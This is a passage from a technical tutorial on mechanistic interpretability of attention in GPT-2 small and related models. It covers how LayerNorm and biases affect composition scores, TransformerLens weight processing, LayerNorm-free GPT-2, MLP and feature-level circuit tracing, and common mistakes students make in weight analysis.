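The second term, from the query bias, remains because it differs between sources. It gives the head a preference for some sources, whatever the current token is. For instance, a query bias could supply the fixed score of 2.5 that made the hand-built induction head attend to BOS when nothing matched. Even if $b_Q$ is zero, LayerNorm contributes $\beta W_Q$, so a student who multiplies only the unprocessed weight matrices will miss this preference.

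The query bias also limits the comparison with temperature, because $\sigma_i$ does not divide the query bias term. Suppose the matching source scores 6 from its match, and the first token scores 4 from the query bias. If the destination's scale $\sigma_i$ doubles, the match contributes only 3 but the query bias still contributes 4, so the head now attends more to the first token than to the matching source.

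The output biases of earlier layers add the same vector to the stream at every position. Without LayerNorm, this vector would add the same amount to every source's score and leave the attention pattern unchanged. But LayerNorm divides the vector at each source $j$ by that source's scale $\sigma_j$. If the vector adds 6 to the score of a source whose scale is 1, it adds only 4 to the score of a source whose scale is 1.5. This raises the first source's score by 2 relative to the second, for a reason unrelated to either token.

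The value bias is simpler. A head's attention weights add up to one, so the bias passes through the average unchanged:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\left(\frac{x_j W_V'}{\sigma_j} + b_V'\right) W_O = \sum_j A_{ij} \frac{x_j W_V'}{\sigma_j} W_O + b_V' W_O$$

The head adds the same vector $b_V' W_O$ at every position in every text. Weight processing moves this vector into the layer's output bias, so it stays in the residual stream when a student ablates the head by setting its averaged values to zero. In an unprocessed model, the same code also removes the value bias's contribution, so the loss can be different.

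### What position vectors add

GPT-2 small adds its position vectors to the stream only once, before layer 0, whereas the ARENA checkpoint supplies them to every layer's queries and keys. The main previous-token head in GPT-2 small, 4.11, must therefore read position from a stream that also contains the outputs of four earlier layers. If those outputs made $\sigma$ three times as large as in layer 0, and no layer had strengthened the position signal, head 4.11 would need a $W_{QK}'$ nine times as large to get the same score from position, because the score is divided by $\sigma$ once for the query and once for the key. A student can still calculate an attention pattern from the position vectors and the weights of 4.11, as for head 0.7, but has to take typical values of $\sigma$ from real text. The calculation also leaves out anything the earlier layers have written about position.

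Values in GPT-2 small can also read position, so a previous-token head may write both the earlier token and its position at B, and the induction head's keys may read either. Strong K-composition between the two heads is therefore not enough to show that they match tokens.

Copied positions also make the pointer-shifting design possible, in which the later head shifts a copied position forward by one. To look for it in a pair of heads $a$ and $b$, a student can put the 1,024 position vectors in the rows of a matrix $P$ and calculate

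$$P \, W_{OV}'^{\,a} \, W_{QK}'^{\,b} \, P^T$$

Each row is the position that head $a$ copied, and each column is a possible source. If the pair uses this design, the largest entry in each row should be one place to the right of the diagonal. The matrix has only about a million entries, so there is no need to factor it. It leaves out any change that MLPs make to the position vectors. It also leaves out $\sigma_j$, which is most likely to matter in the first column.

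According to *Further comments*, models form induction heads more easily when position enters only the queries and keys, as in the ARENA checkpoint. The notes' tentative explanation is that these models have one way to build the circuit, while models with position in the residual stream have two. This could be right if the two routes interfere with each other during training, though a second route might also be expected to help.

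### How processing changes composition scores

Head $b$ reads the residual stream after the LayerNorm gain has scaled it, so the product the model uses has $D_\gamma$ between the two heads' matrices. A composition score computed from unprocessed weights omits $D_\gamma$ and therefore measures a different product.

Suppose the keys of head $b$ read dimension 1 with strength 10 and dimension 2 with strength 1, and the gains for these dimensions are 0.1 and 1. With the gains included, the head reads both dimensions with strength 1. If head $a$ writes only to dimension 2, the K-composition score is 0.10 from the unprocessed weights and 0.71 once the gain is included (ignoring centring and the gain on the query side). The projection kernel is 1 in both cases because head $b$ reads the same two dimensions.

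Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the two measures on GPT-2 small before and after processing. They counted how many of the 20 strongest connections of each kind stayed in the top 20:

| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 19 | 20 | 18 | 57 |
| Composition score | 1 | 4 | 11 | 16 |

They also compared scores over all pairs of heads, for every combination of query, key, value and output weights. The kernel's values before and after processing had an average correlation of 0.989. The composition score's correlation was as low as 0.546 for one combination. After processing, many pairs of heads were among the composition score's strongest connections for both queries and keys, which suggests that the score distinguishes less clearly between Q- and K-composition.

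Scores involving queries and keys changed more than those involving values, and Yamagiwa and colleagues do not settle why. The reason may be that the gain enters $W_{QK}$ twice and $W_{OV}$ once. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the kernel shows a smaller difference of the same kind even though each subspace it compares contains the gain at most once.

The kernel's stability is useful, but the composition score changes partly because processing the weights corrects an error. Only 3 of the composition score's 60 strongest connections joined two labelled heads in the diagrams, which used unprocessed weights. Repeating the ranking on processed weights would be a fairer test.

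### What TransformerLens applies by default

The default changed in 2026, so the same analysis can give different numbers depending on the version of the library:

| Version | How it loads GPT-2 small | Processing on loading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.16 (June 2025) | `HookedTransformer` | Folds LayerNorm's gain and bias, centres writing weights and unembedding, folds value biases |
| 3.0 (April 2026) | `TransformerBridge`, with `HookedTransformer` deprecated | None with `TransformerBridge` |
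| 4.0 (September 2026) | `TransformerBridge` only | None |

The release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), explains that earlier versions reimplemented every model inside the library, whereas `TransformerBridge` wraps the Hugging Face implementation and keeps its weights as they are. To get the old processing, users call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model.

This call is easy to forget when updating a notebook. TransformerLens kept the names and shapes of `W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V` and `W_O`, so code that multiplies them still runs without the call but returns different composition scores. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for direct logit attribution and warns that the unprocessed ones give wrong attributions. The call changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model, and users should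 not make it twice.

According to the same page, processed logits will not match those from Hugging Face. This is mainly because centring the unembedding subtracts the average logit from every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. Students checking the processing should therefore compare probabilities. Notebooks written for `HookedTransformer` need TransformerLens version 3 or earlier. Anyone reporting a composition score should state the version and processing used.

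### GPT-2 models without LayerNorm

Another approach is to remove the division from the model. Elhage and colleagues expected that batch normalization, which folds completely into the weights, could replace LayerNorm, but Baroni and colleagues note that it performs worse in language models. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, instead took the trained GPT-2 small and replaced each $\sigma$ with a constant equal to its average over a few prompts.

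Doing this everywhere at once left the model's loss above 20 or undefined, even with fine-tuning. Heimersheim therefore removed the divisions one at a time and fine-tuned the model briefly after each. The MLPs came first, then queries and keys, then values, which were more sensitive, and finally the unembedding. The first position and end-of-text tokens had their own, larger constant until near the end of the process, which took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

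On OpenWebText, the best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 small that received the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. On The Pile, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

Heimersheim takes this as evidence that treating LayerNorm as linear probably does not hide important behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because the model worked with constants only after fine-tuning had adjusted its weights. But GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, and small errors in each could add up to a failure even if a constant were a good approximation for any single head.

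Baroni and colleagues extended the method to every size of GPT-2. They added a penalty during fine-tuning that discourages $\sigma$ from varying between positions. On a version of The Pile without sequences containing tokens absent from OpenWebText, the losses were:

| Model | Original | Without LayerNorm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
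| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

Further fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.4 to 130, although the median barely changed. The whole increase came from a very small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident.

Baroni and colleagues also used the new models to test how much LayerNorm distorts common methods. Direct logit attribution usually holds the final $\sigma$ fixed, so they compared it with subtracting each head's output before the final LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it is in the ARENA checkpoint. A student who moves from the checkpoint to GPT-2 small should therefore expect the same attribution code to be much less accurate. Attribution patching,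 which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations, did not become more accurate without LayerNorm, so its errors probably come mainly from other nonlinear parts of the model.

Removing LayerNorm also showed that GPT-2 uses the division to make its predictions less confident. Some neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium add almost the same amount to every logit. This has almost no direct effect on the probabilities, but the neurons' output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it and the model becomes less confident. Replacing the activation of any one of the three strongest such neurons with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm, which was overconfident.

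The vectors at the first position were also no longer unusually long, and the share of heads that put at least 30 per cent of their attention there fell from 55 to 45 per cent. Induction heads may therefore behave differently in the two models when there is no match.

These models are useful for studying composition because their attention scores split into exact terms for any text, though the MLPs' outputs are still among the terms. A student could calculate the term that joins heads 4.11 and 5.5 without recording any $\sigma$. Fine-tuning changed all the weights, so they would first have to check that these heads still have high previous-token and induction scores. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code, built on `HookedTransformer`, for loading Heimersheim's model into TransformerLens. As a workaround, the published file stores LayerNorm's gains a million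 times too large, so users have to divide them by a million before analysing the weights.

Catruna and Radoi used the same approach on their masked diffusion models before splitting the induction heads' scores into terms. They replaced each $\sigma$ with a constant, folded the result into the weights, and fine-tuned briefly. The two-layer models recovered fully on the usual measure, perplexity (the exponential of the loss), which was 117.5 before and 117.2 after. But their gain in log probability from repeated text fell from 4.13 to 3.67. In the three-layer models, this gain rose from 4.47 to 4.64, a change smaller than the variation between training runs.

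The same circuit appeared in the converted two-layer and three-layer models, so the analysis probably describes the originals well. But the two-layer models lost about a ninth of their induction while their perplexity stayed the same, so a small change in average loss is weak evidence that conversion preserved a particular circuit.

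## MLPs and features spread over several heads

GPT-2 small still has its MLPs after LayerNorm is removed. Four MLPs act before head 4.11 reads the residual stream, and a fifth acts between 4.11 and 5.5. A student who multiplies the two heads' matrices leaves out all five. Some researchers treat the first MLP as part of the embedding. Others split weights or activations into smaller parts instead of using the head as the basic unit.

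### Why an MLP cannot be multiplied out

Leaving LayerNorm aside, an MLP layer computes

$$m(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}) \, W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $g$ is the nonlinear function applied to each neuron. Put such a layer between a previous-token head $a$ and an induction head $b$. At source $j$, the keys of head $b$ now read the embedding $e_j$, the record $r_j$ from head $a$, and the MLP's output. With a query from the embedding at $i$, the score is

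$$e_i W_{QK}^b e_j^T + e_i W_{QK}^b r_j^T + e_i W_{QK}^b \, m(e_j + r_j)^T$$

The second term is direct K-composition, which the composition score, the projection kernel and the ARENA token test all examine. The third term also depends on head $a$, but it can't be split into an embedding part and a head part because $m(e_j + r_j)$ does not equal $m(e_j) + m(r_j)$.

One neuron is enough to show the problem. Add a seventh dimension to the hand-built circuit, and a neuron that takes the current-token number for B, adds the previous-token number for A, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. It writes the result to dimension 7:

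| Current token | Previous token | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1 |
| B | Not A | 0 |
| Not B | A | 0 |
| Not B | Not A | 0 |

If the keys of head $b$ read only dimension 7, the head can attend to a B that follows an A and ignore every other B. Head $a$ writes only to dimensions 4 to 6, so the product of the two heads' matrices is zero, and so are the composition score and the projection kernel. Yet deleting head $a$ would remove the match completely. Deleting B's embedding would do the same, so the output of 1 cannot be divided between the head and the embedding.

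The number of routes between two heads also grows quickly with the distance between them. Count each MLP as a single step and hold the attention patterns fixed. A route can use or skip each MLP on the way, and at each attention layer it can pass through one of 12 heads or none. Two heads $n$ layers apart then have $2^n \times 13^{n-1}$ routes between them:

| Earlier head | Later head | Routes |
|---|---|---|
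| 4.11 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 4.11 | 6.9 | 52 |
| 4.11 | 7.10 | 1,352 |
| 2.2 | 6.9 | 35,152 |

The product of the two heads' matrices covers one route in each row. Heads 4.11 and 5.5 are an unusually good case because the only other route runs through the MLP in layer 4. A student can compare the two routes by subtracting 4.11's output from the input to 5.5's keys, first leaving the MLP's output unchanged, then recomputing it without 4.11. If the first subtraction removes most of the induction score, the matrix product describes most of the connection.

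There is no such shortcut for distant heads. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) released a tool that traces contributions backwards through GPT-2 small. It follows only links from one attention layer to another, because contributions do not pass linearly through an MLP.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues called their omission of MLPs a major weakness. In GPT-2 small, the MLPs hold two thirds of the weights in every layer. Even a complete account of the QK and OV circuits of all 144 heads would leave those weights unexplained.

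### The effective embedding

The usual repair deals with the first MLP only. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, define a token's effective embedding as the output of that MLP when it receives the token's embedding and nothing from other tokens. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $m_0$ is the first MLP, including the LayerNorm before it, row $t$ of the new table is

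$$E_t = m_0(e_t)$$

$E_t$ excludes the raw embedding. To justify this, McDougall and colleagues subtracted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP and ran the rest of the model as usual. Removing the raw embedding, which is where a two-layer analysis starts, slightly lowered the average loss on 3,000 documents, from 3.047 to 3.044.

GPT-2 small probably depends on its first MLP in this way because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. With $W_U = W_E^T$, the direct path from embedding to logits is

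$$W_E W_U = W_E W_E^T$$

which is symmetric. Ignoring LayerNorm, the direct path would have to give "Obama" after "Barack" the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama". It also tends to predict that the current token will repeat, since each vector has a large product with itself. The first MLP can turn the embedding into a representation of the current token that is separate from any prediction of the next one.

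The choice of vectors can change the result of a weight test. McDougall and colleagues tested head 10.7 for copy suppression using unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys, and the matching token had the highest score in 95.72 per cent of rows. When they used effective embeddings on both sides, the matching token ranked much lower. The head therefore responds to a word that the model predicts, rather than to a repeat of the current word. Raw embeddings on both sides could not have separated these two explanations, because GPT-2 small uses the same vector to embed and unembed a token.

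Duplicate-token head 3.0 shows the opposite pattern, matching tokens much better when the queries are effective embeddings. For the name movers, no combination of vectors gave the matching token a median rank better than 561.

An induction head compares the current token with the token before each source, so effective embeddings belong on both sides of its token test:

$$E \, W_{QK}'^{\,5.5} \, (W_{OV}'^{\,4.11})^T \, E^T$$

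McDougall and colleagues calculated a similar product for Q-composition, $E \, W_{OV}^a \, W_{QK}^b \, E^T$, with a name mover as head $a$ and various later heads as head $b$. The later heads that attended more to a name when the name mover copied it were negative heads such as 10.7, and those that attended less were backup heads, which take over when name movers fail. The composition score does not capture sign, so it could not separate the two groups.

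### What the effective embedding leaves out

In real text, the first MLP also receives a position vector and the outputs of the 12 heads in layer 0. Because the MLP is nonlinear, these inputs change how it processes the token. Later MLPs change the representation again before head 4.11 or 5.5 reads it.

McDougall and colleagues took the predictions that head 10.7 improved most and, in each one, the two tokens it attended to most, excluding the start-of-text marker. For those tokens, they kept only the part of the head's key input that points along the effective embedding, then measured how attention changed. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change. It fell by a median of 0.09, and by 0.19 or more in a quarter of cases.

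They then tried a closer substitute, the context-free residual state, which is the residual stream just before layer 10 when every head can attend only to the first token and the current one. This state includes the output of every MLP before layer 10 but excludes the rest of the text. With this substitute, the median fall in attention shrank to 0.06.

A student could make such tables for the induction circuit by running each vocabulary token after an end-of-text token and recording the residual stream before layers 4 and 5. Each table would take about 154 megabytes. The layer-4 table would supply what head 4.11 copies, and the layer-5 table would supply the input to head 5.5's queries. Neither table would show how the layer-4 MLP responds to what head 4.11 writes.

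The queries of 10.7 are harder to approximate. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's attention using only the unembedding directions in its queries, they recovered 25 per cent of its effect on the predictions, or 61 per cent after an adjustment. When they left the attention unchanged and kept the head's output only from tokens that the model strongly predicted, they recovered 95.2 per cent. So the head attends mainly to predicted words, as the weight test indicated, but the unembedding vector carries only part of the signal. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the rest represents. Similarly, a token test for 5.5 could give us the right rule but the wrong idea of how the model carries it out on real text.

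### Tracing 4.11 to 5.5 through smaller components

Another approach is to divide the weights more finely than heads do. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split each of GPT-2 small's 72 attention and MLP matrices into 6,144 components. A component reads one direction $v_c$ and writes one direction $u_c$, and a gate $g_c$ switches it on or off at each token. Ignoring biases, their approximation of a matrix $W$ is

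$$x W \approx \sum_c g_c \, (x \cdot v_c) \, u_c$$

On average, 32 components of each matrix are on at any token. The gates come from residual-stream features, which the method learns along with the components. The researchers label a component by reading the passages in which its gate is on. *Talking Heads* instead split a head by its singular values, which gives at most 64 orthogonal parts, with no gates.

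Cao, Pruinelli and Thai traced the induction circuit in a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store". It then names John again, as the person handing over a drink, and breaks off before the recipient's name. The letter after a component's number shows whether it belongs to the query, key, value or output matrix:

| Step | Main components | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 attends from "went" to the first "John" | 5740Q and 440Q, with 341K | Follows a name, with name |
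| 4.11 writes its record at "went" | 5690O and 5608O | Follows a name; follows John, James, Joan and similar names |
| 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "went" | 164Q, with 5897K | Name, with token followed a name |
| 5.5 writes at the second "John" | 228O | Induction |

To test the attention steps, Cao and colleagues subtracted the components from the weights and recalculated each head's attention pattern. Removing 164Q and 5897K eliminated 5.5's induction pattern on this sentence. In 4.11, some of the strongest contributions came from components that were active at nearly every token of the sentence, as expected of a head that attends by position. But removing the components that respond to names caused the largest change in attention from "went" to "John", so a calculation from position vectors alone would miss this part of 4.11's behaviour.

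However, the trace does not fully explain the induction step, because "And" follows "Mary" just as "went" follows "John". If the match were only between a name and a token that followed a name, that would not explain why 5.5 favors "went". Cao and colleagues looked for a component meaning "token after John" and did not find one, although 5608O is close to it on the output side of 4.11. Either 5897K responds more strongly at "went" for a reason its label does not capture, or other components account for the difference. The edit shows that the pair is necessary on this sentence but does not show that it is sufficient.

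The link between the two heads is also weaker evidence for K-composition than it first appears. Cao and colleagues found that 5690O in head 4.11 contributes strongly to 5897V, a component of the value matrix that 5.5 uses. They connected this with 5897K because components with the same number share a gate, so they are on at the same tokens. Sharing a gate does not mean that they read the same direction. K-composition requires 5690O to write along the direction that 5897K reads, and the corresponding calculation is a single dot product:

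$$u_{5690O} \cdot v_{5897K}$$

The published link scores also leave out the LayerNorm between the heads. Folding in its gain could raise or lower them, as it does for composition scores.

The evidence for 228O is broader because it does not depend on one sentence about names. Cao and colleagues generated random 60-token sequences, repeated each one, and measured how much more each output component contributed in the second copy than in the first. Among the components that read substantially from 5.5, 228O had one of the five highest scores. Three other high-scoring output components also appeared in the trace. Copying in 5.5 therefore seems to use several components, even though the head's function is easy to describe.

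### Components shared by several heads

Each of these components can extend over all 12 heads in its layer, because Cao and colleagues split the layer's whole query, key, value or output matrix. To link an output component with head 5.5, they required only that at least a quarter of the squared length of its reading direction lie in that head.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, examined such sharing in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method also splits each matrix into components that read and write one direction. It adds the requirement that the components not needed for an input can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, without changing the output much. For one head $h$, the query and key components give

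$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_c \sum_{c'} v_c^T \, (u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h) \, v_{c'}$$

where $c$ runs over query components, $c'$ over key components, and $u_c^h$ is the part of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$. This is a finer expansion than one term for each earlier head. (Their model uses rotary attention, so the dot product also depends on the distance between the two tokens.)

Head 1.1 in this model looks like an ordinary previous-token head, with about 60 per cent of its attention on the token before. Its behaviour depends on one query component, active at 96.7 per cent of tokens, and one key component, active at 99.8 per cent. These components also make other heads in the layer attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component made no distinguishable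 difference.

These heads share a rule for where to attend, but they mostly read from different subspaces when they copy, so each seems to carry forward different information from the attended position. If GPT-2 small works similarly, 4.11 may supply only part of the record that 5.5 reads, and heads such as 2.2 and 3.7 may supply other parts. A composition score for 4.11 and 5.5 would then describe one contribution correctly but understate how much the induction head depends on earlier layers.

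The method may cause some of this sharing. If two heads happen to read the same direction, one component covering both is simpler than two, even if each head can be understood on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the spread of weights over heads as weak evidence and rely more on the effects of removing components.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also studied a larger model, an 18-layer transformer at Anthropic. They trained replacements for attention layers, each with 100,000 features, and every feature could move information using its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Without this restriction, the induction features still relied mainly on the known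 induction heads. *Progress on Attention* describes these results as preliminary.

Heads in different layers can also share features. Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads, and trained a dictionary of features on the heads' value vectors. One dictionary for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. This suggests that heads in different layers carry some of the same information, but it does not show that they form a single unit.

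Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. They learned features from the model's attention outputs and, for each head, read examples by hand of the ten features it contributed to most. The estimate is a judgement based on those examples, but it means that a label such as "previous-token head" usually describes only part of what a head does.

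### Explaining an attention score with pairs of features

Features can replace the outputs of earlier components in the expansion of an attention score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, describes the residual stream at each layer. If feature $f$ has strength $\alpha_f$ at the destination and feature $g$ has strength $\beta_g$ at the source, the score is

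$$\sum_f \sum_g \alpha_f \, \beta_g \; d_f \, W_{QK} \, d_g^T + \text{terms for bias and error}$$

where $d_f$ and $d_g$ are the features' directions. MLPs no longer block the expansion, because the features describe the stream after those MLPs have acted. But the expansion covers one prompt at a time, and the features do not by themselves show which earlier head or MLP produced them. Kamath and colleagues therefore also measure how much each head contributes to links between features in neighbouring layers. Working one layer at a time means that no link can pass through a chain of heads, which avoids the exponential growth in routes.

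They applied this to "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". A small set of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it becomes a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". This is the previous-token step of the textbook circuit. These heads attend mainly because the destination is a first name and the source is a title that comes before names, so their attention depends on content, as in 4.11.

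The heads that later attend back to "Sally" respond to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" in the keys of these heads only, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate. Removing one pair of heads could therefore have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

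A second prompt, which contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", produces the exact match that courses teach. The query's feature for "Mary" matches the key's feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, are weak. One head's score can thus combine an exact match with a match of meaning, and a test based on tokens would detect only the exact match.

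These terms, like those of any expansion of the attention score, don't capture how sources compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the terms that keep competing sources' scores low. When the autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream poorly, part of the score also comes from the error terms.

### Induction that matches meaning

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of individual heads, found that induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often match exact tokens, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. For instance, one head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream", because the feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a textbook induction head would, so only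 its QK circuit differs.

Other heads match a word with its translation, its antonym, or a related family term such as "aunt" with "uncle". Some match the first item of one list with the first item of another. The usual induction score misses all of these because it counts only attention to the token after an exact copy.

A token-to-token matrix can show some loose matches. If a head matches "aunt" with "uncle", the off-diagonal entry for that pair should be large, so a student should read the highest entries in each row as well as count hits on the diagonal. No entry can represent being the first item of a list, because that depends on the surrounding text. A single entry also can't represent a rhyme when the model splits the word into several tokens, as it does with "gleam".

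K-composition can also be impossible to see from the tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written features for Zambia at "a". The later head read these features through its keys. This later head tends to attend between places that do not belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, its median attention to "a" was 0.27.

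The connection is ordinary K-composition, but a table of token pairs would list only the unrelated tokens "Ivory" and "a".

### Is the head still a useful unit?

These results support K-composition as a description of how information reaches a later head's keys, but give less support to the idea that one earlier head and one later head form a complete circuit. Several previous-token heads can share a rule, one induction head can use several kinds of match, and an MLP can combine a record with the current token before the induction head reads it.

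The smaller components are not always better. Each component reads one direction, but exact matching has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, so a component view replaces a single rule, "match equal tokens", with many separate pairs. Luger and colleagues similarly object that methods that divide attention outputs into single directions split copying over many features, when it may be better understood as one behaviour. The name components in 5.5 could be part of a general matching rule, which would explain why the trace had no separate component for "John".

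Results from single prompts can also miss the limits of a rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The features suggested that the head worked for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A test across the whole vocabulary is still the natural way to look for such gaps, as long as its vectors resemble those the model uses.

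There is also no clear proof yet that real language models have attention features that only make sense across several heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a large language model. The shared previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues found is not such a case, because head 1.1 can be interpreted on its own.

In GPT-2 small, heads 4.11 and 5.5 can reasonably remain the main example of K-composition, as long as the pair is treated as part of a larger circuit. A student could test the circuit's size by removing 4.11's output from the keys of 5.5, then also removing the outputs of 2.2, 3.7 and other early previous-token heads. If the first removal eliminates nearly all of the induction score on random tokens, the pair is a good summary. If the score falls a little with each head removed, the record of the previous token is spread over several heads,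 and the student should sum their matrices before testing whether the sum matches equal tokens.

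## Mistakes in students' weight analysis and checks that catch them

Nobody in interpretability seems to have measured which mistakes students make when they analyse weights, or how often. The evidence is learners' write-ups, public study notes, forum posts and warnings in course notes. These show what can confuse people but not how often it does, and people who publish write-ups are probably not typical students. Other mistakes follow from the mathematics, because some wrong calculations run without an error message.

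Some learners skip the weight analysis, and so do some researchers. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, written by a learner, lists what an induction head is, how to reverse-engineer a model's behaviour, and how to find the head from attention patterns and logit attribution, but it doesn't list weight matrices. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with two names, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) say they lacked the time to check the weights of the induction heads for copying and key composition.

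### Notation: formulas that run but measure something else

TransformerLens multiplies weights in the opposite order from the 2021 paper that introduced composition scores. Every QK and OV matrix in GPT-2 small is 768 by 768, so multiplying them in either order runs without an error.

One mistake is to leave the transpose in the Q formula, which swaps the Q and K scores. Another is to copy the paper's formulas unchanged. The supposed K-composition product is then

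$$W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a = W_Q^b \, (W_K^b)^T \, W_V^a \, W_O^a$$

The two middle matrices compare what head $b$'s keys read with what head $a$'s values read. This does not measure composition, which requires comparing what head $a$ writes with what head $b$ reads.

The hand-built circuits can catch both mistakes. In the six-dimensional induction circuit, only the keys of head $b$ read what head $a$ writes. In the version for masked text, both its queries and its keys do. A student's code should give the scores in the first row:

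| Code | Induction circuit: Q | Induction circuit: K | Masked circuit: Q | Masked circuit: K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Order reversed, transpose left in the Q formula | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Paper's formulas copied unchanged | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The induction circuit reveals that something is wrong, and the masked circuit shows which mistake it is.

Loose terms make such errors harder to notice. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of public study notes, uses the single term "QK-composition" for both Q- and K-composition, which hides the difference between them that a misplaced transpose reverses. The notes also describe the copying score as the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive, whereas TransformerLens divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. For eigenvalues of 10, −1 and −1, the fraction is 0.33 but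 the TransformerLens score is 8/12, or 0.67.

Students can also measure attention at the wrong distance. TransformerLens adds a beginning-of-text token by default, which moves every token one place to the right. As arena-in-12-weeks points out, the distance from destination to source doesn't change, because both positions move. A student who changes the distance from $N-1$ to $N$ anyway will measure attention to the earlier copy of the current token, so duplicate-token heads will score high and induction heads close to zero.

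Students who switch models can misinterpret head numbers. In Pythia-160m, which is similar in size to GPT-2 small, *Talking Heads* identifies head 4.11 as an induction head.

### Measurement: numbers without a fair comparison

A student can't tell much from a composition score of 0.05 without knowing that unrelated heads in GPT-2 small score about 0.036. The top of the scale is also easy to misread. Two heads that share 64 equally strong directions score only 0.125, which does not mean that an eighth of the information gets through. *Formalizing composition*, a forum post, proposes a score of 1 for such a connection.

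Comparing scores across layers is risky. Head 5.5 has 60 heads in earlier layers, while a head in layer 11 has 132, so the highest score that arises by chance tends to be larger for the later head. The same score can also correspond to different effects. If the LayerNorm scale at the source is twice as large in layer 7 as in layer 5, the same record in the stream adds half as much to the attention score. When Chen and colleagues compared their own interaction scores with ablation, they treated correlation within a layer as the stricter test, because all the components in a layer feed into the same later components.

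Two students with different versions of TransformerLens may also name different heads, because the default weight processing has changed.

The test text matters too. Wang and colleagues drew random tokens from GPT-2's whole vocabulary and found that heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores. Head 2.2 ranked fourth, behind 3.7 and 6.8, in the 2026 measurements that used only the first 20,000 or so tokens. The choice of tokens may explain the difference. A student who takes a list of heads from a paper should also note how they were tested.

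### Inference: what a result does not prove

A high composition score doesn't prove that the model uses a path. Suppose head 4.11 wrote the same vector at every position and the keys of head 5.5 read it strongly. The attention score for every source position would rise by almost the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the increase. Students can't detect this from the weights alone, because the weights don't show how much the output of 4.11 varies between positions.

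A large contribution on a real prompt may still have little effect. Chen and colleagues traced credit back through the queries of induction heads on the two-name task. Outside layer 0, the top-ranked source was usually duplicate-token head 3.0, which appeared in every trace. But Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for heads that affect those queries and found no significant effect.

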